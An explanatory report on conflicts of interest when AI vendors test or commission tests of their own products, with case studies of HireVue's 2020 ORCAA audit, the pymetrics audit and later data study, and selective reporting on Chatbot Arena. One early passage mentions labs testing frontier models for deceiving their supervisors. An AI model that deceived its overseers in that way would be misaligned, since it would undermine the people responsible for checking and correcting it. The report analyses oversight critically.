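# Conflicts of interest in vendor self-testing for AI harms

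## Who tests, who pays and how a conflict of interest shapes the result

Companies that build AI systems often test those systems for harm themselves, or choose and pay the people who do. Either way, the company has a conflict of interest, because it ought to find out whether its product does damage but earns more if the answer is no. There are practical reasons for this arrangement: the company holds the data, the software and much of the expertise, and outsiders usually need its cooperation to run a serious test. Researchers can partly measure how much the conflict distorts published results, though much of the relevant evidence comes from older fields, particularly accounting and the economics of product quality.

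Two industries supply most of the AI cases, and one is automated hiring. Its vendors (companies that sell or license an AI tool to others) offer software that ranks résumés or scores interviews and tests. The deployers are the employers who use that software on applicants. Many American workers now apply for jobs through such screeners, as Burrows wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, stresses that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still covers these tools. Under the act's disparate-impact provisions, an employer can be liable for a screening practice that shuts out qualified people of one race or sex, even if nobody intended it. That gives vendors a strong reason to publish statistics showing little bias.

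The other industry consists of the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. A lab may gather the results into a risk report, its own published argument about how dangerous its models are. Risk reports are harder for readers to check than hiring audits, because they depend much more on expert judgement. A hiring audit consists mostly of a few ratios that anyone with the data could recompute.

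In both industries it matters who runs the test. In a self-test, the company uses its own staff. In a commissioned audit, an outside party does the work, but the tested company (the auditee) or its customer chose and paid that party. In an independent study, the company neither chose nor paid the outside party and could not have stopped it from publishing. People often use "third-party" for both commissioned audits and independent studies, which hides who chose and paid the tester.

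### The ratio that hiring vendors report

The usual measure of bias in a hiring tool is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes on to the next stage. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. If 50 men and 40 women get through, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

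That figure is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether intended or not. Selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78, below the threshold, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.82. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination, and Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose tool falls below 0.8 can still defend it as necessary for the job. A ratio above 0.8 also shows little if many applicants never stated their sex or race.

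Federal support for the rule has also weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines, which contain the rule, are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind them. In July the National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Civil Rights Act still stands, though, and a New York City law requires employers to publish impact ratios, so the ratio remains the common measure for these tools.

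### Selection, access and reporting

A conflict of interest can change what the public reads even if nobody lies. It can affect which tester the company selects, what the company lets the tester see, and what gets published.

Competent auditors differ in strictness, so a company that shops around can choose a lenient one without asking for favourable treatment. If lenient auditors then win more repeat business, the market as a whole becomes more lenient, even though each auditor reports sincerely. The company may also decide what the audit covers, for example by requesting checks on sex and race but not on age or disability.

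A company can also influence the result less visibly, by limiting access. Testers can examine only the customer data and model version that the company provides, in the time it allows. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who limit what outside evaluators learn about a model and demand very fast turnaround. An evaluator given four days may truthfully report that the tests found no problems, even if a longer evaluation might have found some.

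At the reporting stage, the auditee may have editorial control, the power to change, delay or block what the tester publishes. It may ask for redactions, release a summary but withhold the full report, or drop an unwelcome audit and order another. Gerchick and colleagues report a term for a related practice, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models that give more favorable results. The term is a play on p-hacking, in which some scientists try different analyses until one reaches statistical significance.

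Kalkar and colleagues conclude that frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what is made public. They work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have a stake in the market for outside testing. Their description of the terms is still easy to believe. Outside testers mostly come in when a lab invites or pays them, and a lab that invites them can set conditions. A law against false statements does little about this, since everything published may be true.

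### Bias in honest judgement

Even if a company gave its auditor full access and promised to publish every word, the auditor would still have to decide the unclear cases, and research on accountants suggests that who the client is shifts those decisions. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, described how companies hire, pay and sometimes fire the auditors who ought to be protecting shareholders. It attributed the problem to biased judgement and did not allege corruption.

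Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases on which US accounting rules give no clear answer. The auditors judged whether the company's proposed accounts in each case complied with the rules. Half read that they were working for the company, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those assigned to the investor.

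The gap is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). There was no correct answer to compare with, so the experiment shows that the client mattered but not which group was wrong. But the treatment was very weak. The auditors only read some text about an imaginary client, with no fee and no hope of future work, and they had even signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. A real client of ten years would presumably have a stronger effect.

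Two follow-up experiments, with 112 paid volunteers each, did have a benchmark, a $14 million valuation of a fictional company by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The volunteers sat in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. After advising, the advisers gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it fell within $3 million of the professors' figure. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers still put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, even though the bonus rewarded accuracy. The advisers also misjudged how biased they were. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

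Some advisers in that experiment received a flat $9, some shared in the outcome of the deal, and some hoped for further business from their client. The bias did not differ detectably between these groups. In the other follow-up, everyone received the flat fee and the bias persisted, even among advisers who never met their client. Those advisers seemed less biased, but the difference was not significant. These results cast doubt on a fixed fee as a cure, but they are not decisive, because a real effect of pay could easily go undetected with 56 advisers spread over six conditions. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that changed auditors' pay along with other terms of their work did change what they reported.

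None of these people were auditing AI, so extending the findings to AI testing is an inference, but AI testers have at least as much room for judgement. A bias auditor decides which stage of the hiring process to measure and whether to pool data from different jobs. Someone testing a frontier model may have to decide whether an odd action was an attempt to deceive or confusion, with no professional standard to consult.

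### What happens when a vendor publishes the best of several audits

Selective reporting has an effect that simple arithmetic can show. Take a tool whose true impact ratio is 0.78, a little under the four-fifths line. An audit works from a sample of applicants, so chance moves the measured ratio up or down. Let the standard error, the typical size of that chance movement, be 0.04. An auditor would need about a thousand men and a thousand women to get that precision at the pass rates in the earlier example. (With a hundred of each it would be about 0.13, and a measured ratio of 0.8 would be nearly uninformative.)

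The pass mark of 0.8 is half a standard error above the tool's true value. If the errors are normally distributed, a single audit gives a result of 0.8 or more with probability 0.31. The vendor could instead commission three audits of the same tool on fresh samples and publish only the most favourable. All three would fall short with probability 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.33, so the vendor would have a pass to publish with probability 0.67.

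Dividing a better tool's chance of a published pass by a worse tool's shows how strongly a pass favours the better tool. For a tool with a true ratio of 0.82, that chance is 0.69 if the vendor runs one audit and 0.97 if it runs three and publishes the best.

| What the vendor publishes | Chance of a pass if the true ratio is 0.78 | Chance of a pass if it is 0.82 | Odds a pass gives the better tool |
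|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, whatever the result | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.2 to 1 |
| The best of three | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.45 to 1 |
| The best of ten | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 1.03 to 1 |
| The average of all three | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.2 to 1 |

A reader who first thought the two tools equally likely to be better would be 69% confident about which one is better after a pass from a single audit, but only 59% confident after a pass from the best of three. A pass from the best of ten is almost no evidence at all. I think the bottom row should strike regulators most, because averaging the same three audits and publishing them in full gives nearly three times the odds that the best one gives alone.

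These calculations assume three separate samples. If the vendor re-analyses one set of applicants, the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The calculations also describe tools whose true ratio is close to the passing threshold. A tool with a true ratio of 0.6 would practically never pass at this precision, however many audits its vendor bought. But a vendor that can choose among customers or job types does not have to rely on chance, because the true ratio may differ from one job to the next.

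### A measured case from AI leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models.

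To measure how much such a policy helps a company, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap wide enough on the ranking for four models from other companies or groups. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap is what chance alone would produce, and a company free to choose would publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many versions, but it gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, so the live experiment is the safer evidence.

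Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so how much Meta gained is unknown. Some of the 27 versions may also really be better than others, so the best score may not be due to luck alone. The leaderboard measures what users like, not harm. Still, the case is instructive for safety testing because control over publication was enough for Meta to shape the result, even though an outside body ran the tests and the public cast the votes.

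### Why silence is weak evidence

One possible remedy is to treat whatever a company does not publish as bad news. Two economists showed in 1981 when this works. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes, each holding 0 to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they can assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, in which buyers assume the worst about anything withheld and the seller responds by disclosing everything.

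For hiring tools, the argument predicts that every vendor with a tolerable impact ratio would publish it, and that employers would treat a missing audit as a failed one. But it makes strong assumptions about what buyers know. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's model, they can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom set aside the case in which they can't verify how many pieces of data the seller holds. That case is normal in AI testing, because an employer can't see how many audits a vendor ran last year, or whether it ran any.

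Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, took up a case of this kind. In Golding's model some tests give no usable result, and a firm with a bad result can pretend to be in that position, or claim that it never tested. Firms then publish results above some cut-off and hide the rest. Put quality on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and let p be the share of firms that truly have no result. If buyers care only about average quality, solving the model gives

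cut-off = √p / (1 + √p).

When p is a quarter, the cut-off is one third. Every firm that knows its product is in the bottom third stays silent, and buyers value a silent firm's product at one third, well above the value of the worst products. Half of the silent firms have nothing to hide, but buyers cannot tell them from the half that do. Buyers still treat silence as bad news, but only mildly bad. If p is zero, the cut-off is also zero and the full 1981 result holds.

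People are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. An employer who buys a screening tool once every few years gets very little such feedback.

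Requiring firms to publish their test results can discourage them from testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) model a seller who declines to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When the law forces firms to publish whatever they find, a firm that publishes nothing can credibly say it does not know its product's quality, so it can safely remain ignorant. A duty to publish may therefore need to be paired with a duty to test. Golding was cautious about compulsory testing too. In the 1982 model, it gives firms a reason to improve their products, but whether society benefits overall depends on how much the products improve and what the tests cost.

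## HireVue's 2020 audit

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software for job interviews with no interviewer present. Applicants answer set questions on a webcam, and some also play short psychometric games. Employers can watch the recordings or let HireVue's algorithms score them. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that about 20% of customers used the scoring. For some years the score depended partly on the applicant's face. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that a HireVue executive said in 2019 that 10% to 30% of a competency score could be tied to facial analysis.

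In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On its case page, *In re HireVue*, EPIC objects that the company used a secret algorithm to judge people by their appearance. EPIC also accused HireVue of deception. In the complaint, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it argued that the company had no reasonable basis for telling candidates that it did not use facial recognition or track facial features "for identity recognition purposes". HireVue's denial depended heavily on that qualifier, since software can analyse a face without identifying the person.

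HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to audit its algorithms the following spring. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who runs ORCAA, is best known for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. Her reputation for scepticism made a favourable result more useful to HireVue.

### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA audited HireVue's software in April and May 2020 and dated its eight-page report 15 December. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers only one use of the software, pre-built assessments for hiring people early in their careers, including from college campuses. These assessments score applicants on eight general competencies, such as communication and adaptability, and rank them by those scores. The top applicants go on to an in-person interview, a human reviewer looks at the middle group, and the bottom applicants are eliminated,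 so an algorithm could reject someone before any person had seen the recording.

ORCAA left out custom assessments, which HireVue designs around results that a particular employer cares about, such as sales or performance reviews. This is a serious omission because a model that learns from past performance reviews can also learn the prejudices of the managers who wrote them. In the Brookings paper *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, governance researcher Alex Engler criticizes the audit for skipping the types of model most likely to give biased results.

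ORCAA described its method as "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's background documents, then asked people with a stake in the software how the software could fail and how those failures would affect them. It spoke to HireVue's data science, psychology, legal and product teams, one of its clients, an AI fairness researcher, and three organisations representing minority or neuro-atypical job seekers. ORCAA arranged the concerns on a grid it calls an Ethical Matrix, discussed with HireVue which were most pressing, and helped draw up a list of remedies.

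The audit did not involve testing the software. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, and Engler found no independent analysis of HireVue's data. Even so, ORCAA concluded that HireVue ensures that "every assessment" complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. That conclusion is too broad for an audit of one use, and it relies on HireVue's account of its own tests.

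The report does explain how those self-tests worked. HireVue computed impact ratios before releasing a model and while employers were using it. It treated a ratio above 0.8 as no practical evidence of adverse impact if the sample had at least 400 people, with 50 or more in each group. It also tested whether the difference in pass rates was statistically significant at the 5% level. HireVue withheld an assessment only when it found both practical and statistical evidence of adverse impact. If the evidence was mixed, it would recommend that employers not use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and would monitor it, mitigate the problem or collect more data.

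How strict this rule was depends on the sample size. Suppose one group has 350 applicants, half of whom pass, and another has 50. The second group's measured impact ratio would have to fall to about 0.70 before the difference became statistically significant and HireVue held the assessment back. With those numbers, an assessment whose true ratio was 0.70 would also measure 0.8 or better by chance about a quarter of the time. HireVue's samples may have been far larger, but ORCAA gives neither their sizes nor the measured impact ratio of any actual assessment. The only ratio in the report, 0.93, is a made-up example of the calculation.

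ORCAA also considered whether the scores were valid, but only in a narrow sense. It concluded that the models accurately predict the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. But if the reviewers underrate people with a certain accent, a model that copies them will do the same. Agreement with reviewers also doesn't establish that high scorers will do the job well.

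The audit turned up at least one problem that HireVue then acted on. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, because the recording was inaudible or the answer too short. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often a human scored the videos. ORCAA does not report whether the affected candidates got better or worse scores afterwards.

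Other questions were still open when ORCAA finished its audit. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers, but ORCAA does not report the result, and work on regional accents had not started. HireVue could consider disability only where a customer had the data, which employers often do not collect. Where HireVue reported that a remedy was complete, ORCAA accepted its assurance without checking.

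### What HireVue announced

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that the audit had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written this about "the assessments", but only after explaining that its findings were specific to the use it had considered. With the company's name inserted in brackets, the quotation seems to cover everything HireVue sold. HireVue did mention early-career hiring later in the release, but called it "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that the use was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

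HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, also called the assessment representative in a blog post that day, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), which mentioned plans for further audits. She later defended the word to The Markup, saying that the audited use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That could well be true, because many uses may rely on the same software. But a reader of the announcement would not have known that the auditor had expressly avoided that claim.

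It is also unclear who wanted such a narrow audit. Zuloaga said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, had not limited access in any way, and chose a single use case because ORCAA asked for one. Engler read the report as evidence that ORCAA had proposed something broader. In the report, ORCAA wrote only that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

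HireVue also announced that it had removed facial analysis from all new assessments early in 2020, because better language processing had left it with little to add. Parker gave VentureBeat a franker explanation, citing negative news coverage and an internal finding that the benefit "wasn't enough to justify the concern it was causing". EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint. HireVue's own dates place the decision before the audit or at about the same time, and ORCAA records that the phase-out had begun before ORCAA started work, so the audit deserves little credit for the change.

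ORCAA noted in its report that older models kept using facial data until their annual review. According to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026), HireVue now says it had retired the last of the disputed models by February 2023, two years after the announcement. The settlement resolves a case that Illinois residents brought under the state's biometric privacy law. HireVue denies breaking the law but agreed to pay $3.75 million. The court gave preliminary approval in June 2026 and set a final hearing for 28 October.

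### Who could read and quote the report

Anyone who wanted to compare the announcement with the audit first had to accept a legal agreement. In a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted in full in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. He explained that he would have quoted the relevant passages but had been forced to agree not to share the document in any way. ORCAA did not offer its own copy, and Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue for the download.

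HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because the report was publicly available. In a sense it had been, and many companies release nothing. But the terms kept critics from printing the most useful part, the sentence that contradicted the press release. HireVue has since posted the report on its website as an open PDF.

An applicant who accepted the terms could learn from the report what the eight competencies were, that a low rank can mean rejection without human review, and that some older models still scored facial movement. But the report would not have helped much with a discrimination claim, because it did not give the share of any group that had passed or explain how a disability might affect the score. Applicants also could not tell from it whether their own interview was one of the pre-built assessments or whether their face had been analysed.

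Engler argued in the Brookings paper that under clear professional standards ORCAA's work might count as a case study or review rather than an audit. He contrasted it with an audit of another hiring vendor, pymetrics, whose auditors examined source code and data. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity dismissed the reports from both vendors as "a consulting gig". Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, blamed HireVue more than ORCAA. She called the analysis "very thoughtful" but said turning it into marketing undermined the field's legitimacy. Carrier's organisation offers a course in AI auditing and O'Sullivan's company sells bias monitoring, so both have an interest in stricter standards.

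Parker denied that HireVue had mischaracterised the audit and said he was proud of the outcome, though he too wanted a standard definition of an algorithmic audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, avoided criticising HireVue. He told VentureBeat that if people were unhappy with how the company had released the results, the lack of legal requirements had contributed. ORCAA had commercial reasons for tact, since an auditor known for publicly correcting its clients would presumably lose even more work than ORCAA already did. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will uncover a problem the company cannot fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability".

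### HireVue since 2021, and the Intuit complaint

HireVue (2021) published a second commissioned audit, by Landers Workforce Science, on the industrial psychology behind its tests. In 2023 the company hired DCI Consulting Group for the bias audits that New York City requires (HireVue, 2023). HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that the company "routinely" has third parties audit its tools. In June 2026 it launched a voice-based AI Interviewer (Hirevue, 2026), so how well its software handles different kinds of speech matters at least as much as it did in 2020.

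In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado filed a complaint centred on speech on behalf of a woman identified as D.K., who is Deaf, belongs to the Pawnee people and speaks with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked five tax seasons at Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and earned a bonus each year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit required a HireVue interview. She asked for human captioning. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions. Intuit turned her down, and a later feedback email advised her to "practice active listening".

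The ACLU argues that HireVue's speech recognition probably garbled the complainant's answers before another model scored them. It cites a study of several speech recognition systems, which on average got half the words from deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers wrong. The complaint contains no test of HireVue's own system on deaf speech. ORCAA's report doesn't contain one either. It lists a study of how accents affect transcription and scores, but only as "in progress".

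HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint has no merit because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also denies the allegations and says it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the argument about automated scoring fails, but the argument about captions does not depend on whether Intuit used AI. D.K. was guessing that HireVue's software had produced her feedback, based on the return address and the generic wording. One of the remedies that ORCAA listed as complete in 2020 without checking was a new on-screen message to help candidates "know whether or not they are being evaluated by an algorithm". D.K. mentions no such message in her complaint.

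The complaint is before the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal EEOC, and is not yet a lawsuit. Fisher Phillips' *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny* describes possible next steps, including an investigation, an attempt at conciliation and a letter giving D.K. the right to sue. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, the case page of her co-counsel Public Justice, lists no ruling or settlement, and none had become public by early December 2026.

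## The 2021 pymetrics audit and a 2026 study of four million applications

In the summer of 2020, soon after ORCAA's audit work at HireVue, four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston audited pymetrics, the New York hiring startup that Engler later contrasted with HireVue. They went much further than ORCAA had, reading the source code and trying to trick the code into approving a biased model, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed. In 2026, other researchers, whom pymetrics had not paid, published an analysis of four years of its recommendations to employers and found adverse impact in dozens of jobs. The two groups asked different questions, so both could be right, and the fee of about $104,000 that pymetrics paid for the audit need not explain the difference.

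Applicants to an employer that uses pymetrics play at least twelve short online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Beforehand, the employer has some of its current staff in the role, usually 50 to 100 people, play the same games. A model learns to distinguish how they play from how other people in pymetrics's database play, and recommends applicants who play like the staff. If most of the staff are white men, the model could learn to favour white men even without data on anyone's race or sex.

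Pymetrics tested every model before release on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the software searched for a less biased model, and if it found none, pymetrics did not release a model. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) still assured employers that it debiases each of its algorithms.

### The contract

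Under a contract that ran from March to July 2020, pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 in three instalments for the audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in their 2021 paper on the audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, that the university received the money as a grant. They had all of it before they delivered their findings, they write, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

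Northeastern also kept control of publication. The company could read any paper or report 30 days in advance and strike out its trade secrets, but it could not edit the rest or limit who saw it. If the findings were negative, it could use the 30 days to start fixing the problem, and Northeastern would describe those efforts in the publication. Wilson and colleagues compare this to cybersecurity, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they reveal it.

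On a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the budget and his agreement not to work for a pymetrics competitor. The page also has the report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. At the company's request, they redacted one section, a detailed description of how pymetrics trains its models.

The company had more influence over the questions. Before the work began, the Northeastern team agreed not to challenge its choice of the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness. The team also agreed not to look at combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, because pymetrics feared legal disputes if it gave up accuracy for a kind of fairness that regulators do not require. The team also left out whether the games predict who will do a job well, and how pymetrics re-tests its models each year on actual applicants. The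 yearly re-test is the most important omission for a comparison with the 2026 study. The contract's work plan had scheduled a walk-through of it, but the published audit does not cover it.

The auditors received eight notebooks, files in which pymetrics data scientists build a model step by step. One was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and the last, which got most of the auditors' attention, came with the full data behind a client's model. Pymetrics selected five of the six recent notebooks at random, but the auditors had to trust that it had done so. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics had set up. To check that the notebooks were typical, they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model.

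Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith. They also kept their tests secret from the company, although the work plan had already mentioned training data from a group of "100% white men".

### What the auditors found

The audit is convincing on its main question. The code calculated impact ratios correctly for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client manipulating the staff data. Each time, the software either found a model that passed the test or stopped.

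The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading an unchecked model. Instead, a second data scientist reviewed a checklist of more than 100 questions, and Wilson and colleagues thought this safeguard was reasonable. They also checked how the software handles skipped games. It replaces missing values with the median, and some racial groups had more missing values than others. When the auditors used more accurate methods to fill in these values, the model they tested still had a ratio above 0.8 at pass marks up to the 80th percentile.

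The weak point was the reference group, because a pass means little if applicants for a particular job play the games differently from that group. The auditors could not check this directly. Pymetrics told them that more than 75% of players filled in its survey on race and sex, but in the data behind the 2026 study only 40% of applicants had stated a race. Employers could stop pymetrics from asking, so the two figures may count different people.

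Wilson and colleagues were somewhat reassured by pymetrics' claim that it re-tests each model on real applicants and replaces any that fail, but they had not audited this process. Their audit is therefore good evidence that the company tested its models before release, but it shows very little about what happened afterwards.

### The dispute over corporate influence

Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, was listed last, a position computer scientists often give to the senior author. According to a footnote, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The two sides agreed to write the paper together only after the audit had ended, when pymetrics presumably knew that it had passed.

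*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses the paper as its main example of research with a conflict of interest. FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms, accepted the paper while Wilson sat on its executive committee. Young and colleagues object that the company paid for the work, limited its scope and supplied co-authors. They think it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if it had contradicted the company's claims. Wilson and colleagues had disclosed all of these ties, but the critics think disclosure does not settle whether the work was independent. They draw on medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company-funded drug trials tend to favour the funder, even when their methods are sound.

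Some of this criticism is hard to dismiss, because a joint paper needed pymetrics' agreement even though the contract protected Northeastern's right to publish unfavorable findings. The complaint about marketing is weaker. Young and colleagues argue that pymetrics used the paper's acceptance to advertise its product as "independently audited", but the company post they cite is dated May 2020, before the audit had produced a result. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* is better evidence. It reports that Polli pointed to the Northeastern audit and welcomed New York's law on hiring algorithms. It also describes the audit's purpose as making sure that the tests had no disparate impact by race or gender, a much broader assurance than the auditors gave. Young and colleagues do not point to any error in the code analysis, and they disclose a social relationship with the founder of Parity,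 a pymetrics competitor.

Wilson and colleagues anticipated the objection about money. If only unpaid audits count as objective, they argue, few people without outside funding can afford to be auditors, and universities will exploit the graduate students who do much of the work. They also wanted to give companies a reason to give outsiders access, because researchers who test a hiring tool without permission keep their independence but usually cannot read its code. A published example with public terms might persuade other vendors to cooperate.

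This is a reasonable case for taking the money under a contract like Northeastern's, but a much weaker one for making the vendor's chief executive a co-author, since pymetrics could have supplied facts about its product without that.

### Four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues name pymetrics as the source of their data, so both studies concern the same vendor. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, could see each applicant's score and whether pymetrics recommended them, but not whom the employers hired.

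The 2026 study includes its agreement with pymetrics in an appendix. The agreement mentions no payment, and its terms on publication closely follow those in Northeastern's 2020 contract, including the 30 days' notice and the clause on repairs after negative findings. The research question was much broader, though, and included "various group-level analyses". The company had no veto, but it could have ended the agreement at 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. They also had to delete the data when the agreement ended, so nobody can recheck the results without the company's help. Still, pymetrics deserves some credit for handing over records that made it look bad. The researchers thank Polli for help with the data and Wilson for comments.

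When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact, as the company's own researchers had reported. The models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated separate ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for running hundreds of tests. For Black applicants, 82 of 772 positions met both conditions, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications by Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions met both conditions, and those positions received 14.74% of all applications by Asian applicants.

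Simple numbers show how pooling can hide adverse impact. Suppose that 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 350 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 850 of 2,000 | 850 of 2,000 | 1.0 |

In one example, job A has adverse impact against Black applicants and job B against White applicants, but their combined results look perfectly fair. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives a similar example with warehouse and finance jobs.

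In the real data, large disparities seldom cancelled out this neatly, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution probably mattered more. Suppose 500 White applicants pass in each of four jobs of the same size, while 350 Black applicants pass in the first job and 500 pass in each of the other three. The pooled ratio is 1,850 / 2,000 = 0.925, even though a quarter of the Black applications went to a job with a ratio of 0.70.

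Vendors have a legitimate reason to pool data across jobs, because ratios for jobs with few applicants are noisy. Noise affects the 2026 results too, because the significance test checks only whether two groups' rates differ, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. Suppose every position had a true ratio of 0.90, with 200 Black and 730 White applicants, roughly the average in this data. By chance alone, about 6% of positions would measure below 0.8 and count as having adverse impact, compared with the 10.6% the researchers found.

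But chance cannot explain the low ratios at the largest positions. About 19 of the 82 positions received 80% of the affected applications, or about 1,700 each. With that many applicants, a position with a true ratio of 0.90 would almost never have a measured ratio below 0.8. The share of applications affected is therefore a more reliable finding than the number of positions affected.

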